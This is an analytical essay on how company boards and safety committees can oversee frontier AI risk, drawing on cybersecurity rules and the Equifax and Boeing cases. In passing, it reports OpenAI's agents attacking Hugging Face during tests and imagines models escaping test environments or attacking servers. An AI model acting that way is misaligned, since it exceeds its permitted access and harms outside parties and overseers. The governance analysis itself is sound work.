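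OpenAI's rules on Apollo talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee like the one who stopped a director in the hallway therefore could not discuss a concern in depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

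Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The programme is a pilot, so this may happen, but the limits on conversations are the most likely to keep assessors from learning things that managers have not thought to share.

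Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The research may make OpenAI's models safer, but the committee should not count it as an independent check.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This is closer to what directors need than a review of tests that management chose. The SSC could use its right to the Group's resources to ask METR and Apollo to send it their complete findings, as Transluce will, and to do so before OpenAI decides whether to release the models involved.

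## Cybersecurity as a precedent

Before AI, boards had to learn to oversee cybersecurity, another technical, fast-moving risk. In the early 2010s few directors knew much about computer security, and the staff who did usually worked several levels below the chief executive. Regulators in the United States and Europe have since written rules for how boards should oversee it. Some regulators make companies describe their oversight publicly, some give directors duties and training, and others expect directors to be competent in the subject.

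| Rule | Main method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, 2023 | Disclosure | In force, but bank trade groups want it withdrawn |
| EU NIS2 directive, Article 20 | Duties, liability and training | In force, but some countries were still without a national law in July |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 5 | Duties and training for financial firms | Has applied since January 2025 |
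| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation, amended 2023 | Competence and duties | Fully in effect |
| European Central Bank policy, 2024 | Competence | In use, case by case |

### Making companies describe their oversight

According to the online guide *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*, Item 106 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules requires listed companies to explain in each annual report how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what part managers play. They must also name any committee responsible and describe how directors hear about the risk. The rule does not require a company to have a committee, an expert or a good process. A company whose board ignored the subject could comply by admitting it, though the embarrassment of doing so is supposed to push boards towards better oversight.

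The SEC's March 2022 draft rule would also have required companies to name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. Critics objected that there were too few such people and that boards would feel pushed to give a seat to someone who knew only one subject. The SEC dropped the idea, reasoning that managers do most of the work on security and that directors with broad skills can oversee them. As a result, researchers who want to know whether expert directors help still have to guess from biographies who the experts are.

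On April 10, 2026, five bank trade groups asked the SEC to rescind, or at least narrow, Item 106 and a related duty to report serious attacks promptly, according to freewritings.law. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), points out that banks already answer to other regulators on cybersecurity. ICBA (2026), which represents small banks and co-signed the letter, adds that the rule singles out cybersecurity above all other risks and that published details could help attackers.

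The objection that disclosure gives attackers a roadmap has some force for descriptions of a company's defences, but almost none for the part about the board, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the name of a committee. The SEC has been loosening other disclosure rules, but its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal from November, does not list Item 106 among the provisions it would amend.

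### Giving directors duties

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors such as energy, hospitals and transport. Under Article 20, a company's "management body" must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out (EUR-Lex, 2022). National law must allow members of that body to be held liable for the company's violations and must require them to take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability.

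The directive does not define "management body". Under Irish government guidance, it means whoever effectively runs the organisation, according to Inside Privacy's *Irish NCSC Issues Cyber Governance Guidance for Management Boards*. That could include executives as well as outside directors, so a company might satisfy the rule mostly by having managers approve their own plans.

EU countries have to write a directive into national law before it binds companies, and only six of the 27 had done so by January 2025, three months after the deadline. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court over the delay, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission has also proposed amendments to make the directive clearer and easier to comply with.

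DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Because it is a regulation, it applied throughout the EU at once, from January 17, 2025 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2022/2554*, 2022). It is also much more specific about the board's work. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for the firm's technology risk (Advisera, *Article 5*). The body must set the level of risk the firm will tolerate, approve the internal audit plans for technology, and allocate and review the budget. It must also set up reporting channels to learn of at least the major incidents.

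Board members must keep their knowledge up to date with regular training. Leonardo Giani, a researcher at the European University Institute, writes in *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* that directors need not all be IT experts but "cannot passively oversee".

Two of DORA's duties, setting the company's risk tolerance and approving the budget, would fill gaps at AI developers. No developer's published safety framework describes in much detail how much risk the company will tolerate, and under a rule like Article 5 the directors would have to decide that themselves. A board that approves the safety budget would also have to weigh safety against cost directly. Managers under pressure would like to trim costs such as the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring.

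### Asking directors to be competent

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York DFS Proposes Amendments to its Cybersecurity Regulations* (2022) reports that the department's draft amendments of July 2022 would have required a board, or one of its committees, to have "sufficient expertise and knowledge" to oversee cyber risk or to take advice from people who did. The final version, from November 2023, requires "a sufficient understanding" of the subject, a lower standard that a director could plausibly meet with a few days of training.

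The department also softened other parts. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, notes that the drafts would have required large companies to hire outside auditors every year. After companies objected, the department accepted internal auditors and let each company decide how often to audit based on its own risk assessment.

The final regulation still requires the board, or whichever senior group governs the company, to make managers maintain a security programme, to review their reports regularly, and to confirm that the programme has enough resources. The last duty used to belong to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who protects a company's systems. The department moved it because boards and top executives, not CISOs, allocate funds. The CISO in turn must promptly report serious incidents and major programme changes.

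The amendments took effect in stages and are now all in force (Venuto, 2026, *23 NYCRR 500 for Hudson Valley Insurance Agencies and Financial Services*). The department considered AI in 2023 and declined to give it its own section, but told companies to include AI in their risk assessments.

Since March 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has expected each bank's board to have at least one non-executive member with recent expertise in technology and security risk (*New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks*, 2024). It considers five years of practical experience an adequate threshold. The ECB introduced the policy after its supervisors found that bank boards collectively knew too little about technology. The policy works because the ECB already assesses the suitability of bank directors and can ask a bank why nobody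 on its board qualifies, whereas no agency vets the directors of AI developers.

### Do committees and expert directors reduce breaches?

There is much less research on board oversight of cybersecurity than on banks' risk committees, and the results conflict. In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Information Systems*, Julia Higgs, Robert Pinsker and colleagues examined the breaches American companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than those without one. Recently formed committees accounted for most of the difference, and the link faded as a committee became established. After breaches by outsiders, share prices fell less at companies with a technology committee than at those without one.

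Shinichi Kamiya, René Stulz and colleagues found more encouraging results in a study later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Successful attacks were less common at companies whose boards paid more attention to risk, which the researchers measured largely by whether the board had a risk committee. Stulz was also among the economists who found mixed results for risk committees at banks.

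Both studies count only breaches that a company noticed and disclosed, which makes the effect of good oversight hard to see. Suppose two groups of companies would each suffer 100 breaches without committees. The first group has no committees, and its staff detect and report half of the breaches, so the public hears of 50. In the second group, committees cut breaches to 80 but also improve detection, so staff report three quarters and the public hears of 60. A researcher would find 20% more breaches in the second group, although it had 20% fewer.

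The result for young committees fits this explanation, since a new committee may well uncover old problems. It also fits a simpler one, that boards create committees because the company has just had trouble. The studies do not show which matters more. The share-price result avoids part of this problem because it compares companies after a breach, though investors may have been reassured merely by the committee's existence.

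A 2024 report by the companies Bitsight and Diligent compared the security ratings of 4,149 medium-sized and large companies in several countries. Bitsight rates companies by scanning their systems from outside, so its ratings do not depend much on what a company admits. Companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit committee or a specialised risk committee had an average rating of 700, on a scale that runs to 900. Those with an expert on the board but on neither committee averaged 580.

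That is a large gap, and it agrees with MSCI's finding about AI experts whom boards recruit but barely use. But only about 5% of the companies had an expert director, so the comparison rests on roughly 200 companies split into two groups. Well-run companies may also be better both at security and at putting directors on the right committee. Bitsight sells security ratings and Diligent sells software to boards, so neither is neutral.

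The evidence is too weak to show that a cyber committee prevents breaches, so an AI company shouldn't cite it as proof that a safety committee works. It does suggest measuring the time between a break-in and its discovery, or between discovery and the first call to a director, because these times are harder to distort than a count of incidents.

### Equifax in 2017

Equifax collects credit records on most American adults, few of whom ever chose to deal with it. On March 8, 2017, the US government's computer emergency team warned the company about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many websites use. Security staff forwarded the warning to about 400 people the next day and told them to fix the flaw within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their records. Attackers got in on May 13, stayed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million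 people.

Equifax had a tool for inspecting traffic on that site, but it had not worked for 19 months because a digital certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate on July 29, they saw suspicious traffic almost immediately. The chief executive, Richard Smith, later gave Congress the dates when people inside and outside the company learned of the breach.

| Date in 2017 | Who heard, or what happened |
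|---|---|
| July 29 | Security staff notice the suspicious traffic |
| July 31 | Smith hears of it |
| August 2 | Equifax hires outside investigators and tells the FBI |
| August 15 | Smith learns that the attackers have probably stolen personal data |
| August 22 | Smith tells the board's lead director |
| August 24–25 | The full board hears in telephone meetings |
| September 7 | Equifax tells the public |

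The lead director learned of the attack 24 days after staff noticed it and 20 days after the FBI learned of it. Smith could say in his defence that large companies see suspicious traffic constantly, and that at first nobody knew how bad this attack was. That explains the delay in the first two weeks better than in the last week, when he knew that the attackers had probably taken personal data.

Telling the directors sooner would not have saved the data, because staff had shut the website down on July 30. It could have improved Equifax's response. The company's help site for consumers struggled with the traffic, and staff mistakenly sent some people to a fake copy of it.

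Equifax's directors had a better chance to act two years before the company's 2017 data breach. According to a Senate investigation published in 2019, Equifax's internal auditors found in 2015 that the company had more than 8,500 known security flaws it had not fixed, and they never did a follow-up audit. The board had a technology committee at the time, and a question from it in 2016 about how many of those flaws were still open might have done more good than many briefings on hackers.

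The company's chief security officer reported to the head of the legal department, while a different executive ran the computer systems. Congressional investigators found that this split left nobody clearly responsible for making sure fixes happened. Having separate risk leaders could leave similar gaps at OpenAI.

Regulators then imposed duties on Equifax's board. In June 2018, banking regulators from eight states ordered the directors to review and approve a written assessment of the company's security risks. In a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and others, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and to have its board or a board committee certify its compliance every year. New York also extended its cybersecurity regulation to credit-reporting companies.

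### Where frontier AI is different

Cyber risk mostly comes from outsiders, and nobody on the board or in management wants them to succeed. Part of AI risk is the same, and a security committee's methods carry over directly to thieves who want a model's weights and criminals who want to misuse the model. But AI risk can also come from a company's own systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, running in its tests with access it had given them. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is a dishonest employee, whom companies have always found harder to guard against than an outside intruder.

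Better cybersecurity protects a product the company wants to sell. It costs money and can delay a launch, but it seldom means giving up the sale. An AI safety committee may conclude that the product itself is too dangerous to release, and the more revenue the product would bring in, the more reason the company has to overrule the committee. Disclosure and training help directors who lack information or attention, but they do little when a board understands the danger and still wants the income. Such a board needs someone with the right to block the release.

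Cybersecurity has some of the same conflict. The people whose records Equifax lost were not its main customers and could not take their business elsewhere, so the company had less reason to protect them than a bank has to protect its depositors. This is partly why security rules became strict. The argument for AI rules is similar but stronger, because the people a dangerous model could harm may have no link to its developer.

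**Common standards.** A director who knows little about computers can still ask which widely used standard the company follows, where it falls short and when it will catch up. NIS2 tells governments to encourage the use of European and international standards, and outside auditors can certify a company against some of them. DORA requires financial firms above the smallest size to run realistic attacks on their own systems at least every three years, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. AI developers, however, write their own thresholds and tests, so a director who asks how the company compares with others may get an answer based largely on the company's own measures.

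Directors can learn from other companies' cyber incidents because attacks are frequent and public agencies collect data on them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has counted thousands of incidents in a single year and can sort them by sector. The EU's NIS2 directive adds to this record. It requires a company to send its national response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. Companies can also report near misses voluntarily, and ENISA receives anonymised summaries every three months.

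California's SB 53 is creating a smaller version of cybersecurity's incident record for AI. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and the state will start publishing anonymised annual reports in 2027. But much of the law's definition of such an incident depends on death or injury, so a model breaking out of a test without hurting anyone may not count. Near misses are a large part of what makes the cybersecurity record useful, and they may be most of what anyone can learn from in AI, since the worst accidents have not happened yet.

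Almost every large company now has a chief information security officer (CISO), and directors know roughly what the job involves and whom to call. New York's cybersecurity regulation sets out what the CISO must report. AI developers have no standard equivalent. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI has assigned responsibility for different risks to different research leaders under its head of safety.

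### What a safety committee could borrow

Overseeing cybersecurity and overseeing AI differ mostly in how well directors can judge the risk and whether they will act on it. The habits boards have learned from cybersecurity rules depend less on either, and an AI developer could adopt most of them within a few months.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for regular reporting in a fixed format. A cyber committee usually sees the same few figures at each meeting, such as how many serious security flaws remain unfixed and for how long. An AI committee could see how many models run internally with reduced safeguards, how many monitoring alarms staff overrode, and which tests managers have changed since the last meeting. None of this information shows how dangerous a model is, but a sudden change in any of it is a reason to ask questions.

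A deadline for telling directors about problems would address the failure at Equifax. It should run from when staff become aware of a problem, as the reporting deadline does under NIS2. The SEC's rule on serious attacks gives a company four business days to disclose, but only from when it decides that the attack is material, so managers have a lot of discretion over when the deadline starts. An AI company's charter could require the safety lead to call the committee's chair within 24 hours of staff learning that a model has escaped a test environment. The call would usually take five minutes, and it would be required even if nobody yet knew what the model did.

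One named person should have the duty to make that call, and a deputy should have it when the post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, went months without a chief risk officer.

New York requires written plans for responding to incidents, and the 2022 draft would have required companies to test theirs periodically. Many companies run these tests as tabletop exercises, with directors taking part. An AI developer's exercise might begin on a Saturday night, with an outside company complaining that a model is attacking its servers. Participants would have to work out who can shut the model down and whether that person needs permission, and from whom. If the chief executive is on a plane and the model is halfway through an expensive training run, they would also need to know whether the committee's chair can order a stop and whether the engineers would obey someone they have never met.

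A rehearsal might have shortened the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models, because someone running the exercise would probably have asked which tool was supposed to raise the alarm.

Disclosure would be the easiest part to copy. Few American listed companies say how their boards oversee AI. A rule modelled on Item 106 would make frontier developers name the responsible committee, say how and how often it hears about severe risks, and state whether it can stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet could each do that in a page. An SEC rule would not cover unlisted developers, so California could require the same information in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already mandates.

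## Whether part-time directors can oversee frontier AI risk

An AI developer could adopt every habit that boards learned from cybersecurity and still have a committee that never changes a decision. Sceptics expect this result for four reasons:

- Directors work part-time and have only a few hundred hours a year for each company.
- The evidence about a model is technical and goes out of date within weeks.
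- Experts have no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough to release.
- Competition punishes a company that delays.

If all this is true, they conclude, a committee can only ratify, meaning approve what managers have in effect already decided.

### Twelve hours for each model

Estimates of directors' hours vary. Spencer Stuart (2024) found that directors of American public companies spent an average of 242 hours a year on board work, including travel and preparation. Another Spencer Stuart survey put the figure at 321 hours, based on only 95 replies to a follow-up question. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors' time rose from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300 over a decade. Board meetings alone take nearly 90 hours, according to Fortune (2025).

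OpenAI released six major models between February and November 2026, an average of one about every eight weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dates GPT-5.3-Codex to February 5, GPT-5.4 to March 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to July 9. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on April 23. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates that launch to September 3, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2 Astra under November 18.

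| A director's time | Hours a year | Hours for each of six releases |
|---|---|---|
| All board work | 300 | 50 |
| Committee work at ten hours a month | 120 | 20 |
| Committee work at six hours a month | 72 | 12 |

The two lower rows, which represent a busy committee, are more realistic because directors also have to deal with strategy, pay and accounts. In the Spencer Stuart survey with the follow-up question, 43% of public company directors spent at least six hours a month on audit committee work, and 18% spent at least ten.

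Even these figures are generous, because a safety committee also has to consider training runs, incidents, changes to the safety framework and models the company withholds. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent safety documents in autumn 2026, mostly for smaller releases and updates.

A director with twelve hours could do little more than read one system card. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put Anthropic's card for those two models at 319 pages and admitted to skipping parts of it. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than ten and a half hours. Anthropic published that card on June 9, 2026, and three more within twelve weeks: the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1.

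The directors do not have to divide their time equally among the models, though. If only two of the six crossed a new capability threshold, a director with 120 hours could spend 60 on each, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Five directors sharing the work would have 300 hours per model. That should be enough to question a safety case properly if they pick the right two models, but at present they would depend on managers for that choice.

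Directors do not seem very worried about time. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% said board meetings were long enough to cover the relevant topics. But several complained that management presentations used up time they wanted for discussion. One director suggested sending presentations out several days earlier, which would take almost no effort.

### Evidence that goes out of date

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The company was right to act quickly, but a committee that meets quarterly could have learned of the release and its reversal at the same meeting.

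A model can also change after launch without a new version. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-6 Astra came with an experimental feature for keeping notes during long tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that the feature would become the default within weeks. Tests done without it would cover a slightly different product from the one most customers ended up using.

The documents directors read can also change after publication. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its 319-page system card, which had described the model's alignment risk as "low" while a later section called it "very low". The mistake overstated Anthropic's assessment of the risk, so it probably did no harm. But for 16 days, anyone who read only the summary, as a busy director might, had the wrong rating.

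The pace of AI development is a serious problem for directors who try to judge every test result, but less so if they set rules for when a result expires. For example, they could require new tests whenever the company gives a model a new tool or changes a default setting, and ask for a one-page list of what has changed since the last report.

Few boards look for members who could follow the technical evidence. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% said specialised expertise was very important in the next recruit, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture. A safety committee of generalists chosen for cultural fit would be much closer to the sceptic's picture than OpenAI's is.

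### No agreed measure of safety

AI has no equivalent to aviation's numerical limit on catastrophic failures. Campos and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits such failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

A board could still set a limit for its own company. Campos and colleagues describe a relationship between the risk a company will tolerate, how capable its model is and how well its safeguards work, in which any two determine the third.

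Suppose the directors accept at most a 1% yearly chance that a model enables a major attack, and the safety team estimates an 8% chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least seven-eighths of the risk. A filter that removes only 80% leaves a 1.6% chance, so the company cannot release the model.

The 8% is the weak point, because it comes from expert judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the true figure is 16%, safeguards that remove seven-eighths of the risk leave 2%, twice the limit, and nobody would know. The calculation is still useful, because directors and outside experts can argue about an estimate of 8% more easily than about whether a model is "safe". It also makes it harder for managers to wait until they have seen the results before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

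Campos and colleagues write that few safeguards exist for the most serious AI risks, so developers mostly have to control the risk by limiting what their models can do. Taking a written limit seriously can therefore be expensive, because a company may have to hold back a model it has already paid to train.

### What a delay costs

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, only a month after its previous update and amid reports of a "Code Red" inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives said the model was not a response to Google's Gemini 3, since they had been working on it for many months. That may well be true, but a rival can still affect when a model launches, and the launch date is what a safety committee would want to change.

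Competition can also change how much risk a company accepts, which the board is supposed to decide. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

Analysts notice when a company slows down. Constellation Research wrote in September that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, although OpenAI had already released four major models that year before Astra.

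However, when a company releases models frequently, it loses less by cancelling one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 51 days after it confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A carmaker that scrapped a new car might not have a replacement for years.

A long halt to training is much more expensive than stopping a single release, because it also delays every later model. Competition therefore leaves a committee plenty of room to stop a bad release but much less to slow development. The sceptic's conclusion is too strong for launches, but it may be about right for the pace of development unless the committee's powers are unusually secure.

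### Checking the process

Defenders of part-time oversight reply that directors only have to check that the testing process is sound, not repeat the tests. In an hour, a director can ask whether the testers finished before managers chose the launch date, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing a score, and who disagreed and where they wrote it down. A safety team that expects these questions will probably prepare better answers.

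Checking whether the answers are true takes more than an hour. Schuett and colleagues warn that reviewing a company's risk management properly requires unusual expertise and a lot of time, so a part-time ethics board might not be able to do it. The same concern applies to a part-time committee of directors.

A sound process can still produce a wrong answer if nobody yet knows how to test for a danger. Checks on the process mainly catch carelessness and pressure, which cause many failures, including the failure to use monitoring tools before the Hugging Face attack.

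### A power that nobody seems to use

A second reply is that a committee's right to halt releases can change what managers do even if the committee never uses it. Suppose a company plans to release ten models, three of which have weak filters. If managers expect the committee to refuse those three, they fix the filters first, and the committee approves all ten. If the committee never reads the reports, managers submit the three weak models unchanged, and the committee still approves all ten. The approval rate is 100% in both cases, so it does not measure whether the committee is effective.

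Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee's questions had delayed OpenAI models many times suggests some influence of this kind. The Stulz team also concluded from interviews with bank chairs that risk committees do challenge managers, though open disagreement was rare. But committee chairs are not neutral witnesses, and Stokel-Walker notes that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. The law professor Ellen Aprill told him it was "really hard to know" how well a company is governed, because companies don't have to publish much.

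A company could get better evidence of the committee's influence by keeping the first draft of each safety case and comparing it with the version the committee approved. If staff added tests or strengthened a filter because they expected questions from directors, the two versions should differ, and staff could explain why in an anonymous survey. If the versions are nearly identical year after year, either the first drafts are excellent or the committee has no influence.

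If outsiders keep finding faults after release that staff had already reported internally, the committee that approved the models is a rubber stamp. Reviews that became shorter whenever a rival launched a model would also suggest this.

Directors could test themselves. An outside assessor could write a realistic safety case with a serious error, such as relying on a filter and a monitor that the same trick can defeat, and mix it in with the genuine papers. The chair would have to know about it so that nobody acted on the false report. The exercise would take a few hours of the directors' limited time, and managers might find it insulting, but it would show whether members read what they approve.

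Resignations are the most visible sign that a committee lacks influence. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside ethics board on AI and policing. According to Schuett and colleagues, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations made public a lack of influence that years of polite advice might have hidden. Directors who leave a safety committee could do the same, if confidentiality agreements allow them to explain why.

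### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing is a difficult case for defenders of these committees because its board created one after a disaster and another serious failure followed.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. The lenient standard that courts apply to business decisions does not cover this duty, but plaintiffs seldom win because they have to show bad faith.

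In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, allowed the main claim against Boeing's directors to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and no trial had tested them. According to the complaint, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and the board had no regular process for discussing it. Managers decided when to tell directors about safety. The board held its first call about the 2018 crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

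The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, with no admission of wrongdoing. The company also agreed to add a director with relevant safety expertise.

Boeing's board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, whose remit covered manufacturing as well as design. In 2021 the company appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer. The committee's members came to include David Joyce, who had run GE's aircraft-engine business, and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot. Formally, this arrangement was close to what a bank must have, with more relevant expertise than many bank committees.

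On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that nearby rivets could be repaired. Nobody recorded that the panel had been opened, so no inspector checked that the bolts had been put back.

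In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for the door plug blowout on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had been unclear for at least ten years, and its attempts to correct repeated lapses had not worked. The NTSB's probable-cause statement does not mention the board or its safety committee. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in February 2024 that there was a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and that people at all levels lacked awareness of the company's safety measures.

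No director at Boeing could have noticed four missing bolts. But a procedure there had gone wrong for ten years, and part-time directors are supposed to catch that kind of process failure without being engineers. The case therefore seems to weaken the argument that directors need only check the process. That argument holds only if someone gives them the right facts about the process, such as a list of problems that auditors have found more than once.

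Executive pay may also have worked against the committee. Financial results had counted for 75% of the annual bonus score for executives in Boeing's commercial aircraft business. After the accident, when the committee was more than four years old, the company raised the weight of safety and quality in that score to 60%.

The legal duty to monitor would not necessarily have helped. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a monitoring system, and Boeing plainly had one after 2019. Having a committee could likewise protect an AI company's directors from a lawsuit even if an engineer switched off a filter for a test and left no record to remind anyone to switch it back on.

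### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to give directors more time. A full-time director would have about 2,000 hours a year, nearly seven times as many as an ordinary one. But Sikora warns that boards can increase directors' hours only so far before people question their independence. Someone who earns their whole living from a company has more to lose by opposing it. The stock exchange's independence test would not catch this conflict because it does not count directors' fees. A fixed, non-renewable term with pay agreed in advance would help.

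Few suitable people would chair a safety committee full-time. Kolter would have to give up running a university department, and his outside career is part of what makes him independent. A part-time chair who works more days is a reasonable compromise. Most respondents to Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment* survey put an ordinary directorship at 20 to 40 days a year and a board chair's job at 40 to 60. A safety committee's chair could work 100 days a year and still keep another post.

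Staff would probably be better value than extra directors. Six full-time analysts would work 12,000 hours a year, 40 times as many as one director. Even at $1 million each, including salaries and equipment, they would cost $6 million, a small sum for a frontier developer. The committee would have to hire them, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them, because otherwise they would in effect work for management.

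A second layer of review can also weaken the first. Schuett and colleagues point out that if other teams rely on an ethics board's work, they might assess risks less thoroughly. A committee's analysts could have the same effect on a company's safety team. The analysts should therefore test samples of the team's work without announcing which ones, and leave the team responsible for the full assessment.

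Schuett and colleagues also argue that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, and suggest internal audit. Auditors who report to the safety committee could tell it which problems keep coming back, information that Boeing's directors needed. One difficulty is recruitment, since auditors who check AI tests have to understand them, and people who do can earn more by building models. Auditors also mostly check whether staff follow the rules, so they may not notice when a rule is bad. Outside assessors, like those now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, can fill some of that gap, but they take up staff time and depend on the company for access.

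Setting triggers in advance would save directors time when they are most pressed. If a company settled its thresholds and safeguards before the final training run, as Campos and colleagues recommend, directors could spend several unhurried meetings on the rules. When a model crossed a threshold, the required response would already be in writing, and managers would have to argue for an exception.

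Such triggers will sometimes stop a harmless model. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on each model, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, about a third of harmless models will set off at least one alarm. Repeating each failed test once, and stopping only if it fails again, cuts that to less than 1%. The committee should fix the number of repeats beforehand, because otherwise managers could repeat a test until the model passes. Someone also has to keep looking for dangers that the triggers don't cover.

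Sharma suggested that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before each launch and work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to cash, financial forecasts and pay. The company would need to set aside only the shortfall, not its entire budget for the quarter. If a new model is expected to bring in $2 billion over 90 days and a delay would save $300 million in running costs, the shortfall is $1.7 billion. Holding that sum in cash means not spending it on computing power, which is a real sacrifice when rivals are spending everything they can raise.

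If delaying a launch cuts everyone's bonus, few people in the company will support the safety committee. The company could calculate bonuses as though the launch had happened on time, and promise customers a delivery date only on condition that the model passes its safety review.

At OpenAI's recent pace, a 90-day delay is longer than the gap between releases. A newer model would probably be ready by the time the delayed one could launch, so the delay would often amount to cancellation. That may be a reason to allow for one cancelled release a year, which is easier to plan for than a pause of unknown length.

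None of these measures works if managers can ignore them. Sharma recommends that any bypass of a safeguard be reported promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for whoever authorised it. Those consequences would have to apply to the chief executive too, and usually only the full board could impose them.

### The case for outside regulation

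Some people think a company's directors are the wrong people to decide how much danger the public should accept. Campos and colleagues argue that in principle regulators should set that limit through democratic processes, as the FAA does for aircraft. A company would then have to meet the limit even if its directors disagreed. Neither California nor the EU sets a numerical limit for AI, so in practice developers choose their own.

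Regulation would also deal with competitive pressure better than any committee could, because a committee governs only one company. If every developer must pass the same test before a launch, a company that waits does not fall behind others that are also waiting.

Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's committee, accepts much of this argument. He wrote that reducing the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination. He also thinks individual developers can do a lot to improve matters before then by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards, all of which a board committee member can press for.

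Boeing's case is also a reason not to expect too much from regulators. The FAA had an exact limit for catastrophic failures, legal powers and decades of experience, but it let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf. The NTSB found that the FAA's inspections and enforcement had failed to make Boeing fix its repeated problems with removing parts. Silicon Valley Bank's resident supervisors did not prevent its collapse either.

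An AI regulator would start with much less knowledge than the FAA and would struggle to compete with developers for the same small pool of experts. It would also need someone inside each company with the authority to act on its findings. A letter from the regulator about a weak safety test is more likely to change something if it reaches directors who can delay the launch and have staff to check the company's reply. The committee would also find it easier to refuse a chief executive if it had to explain its approvals to a regulator.
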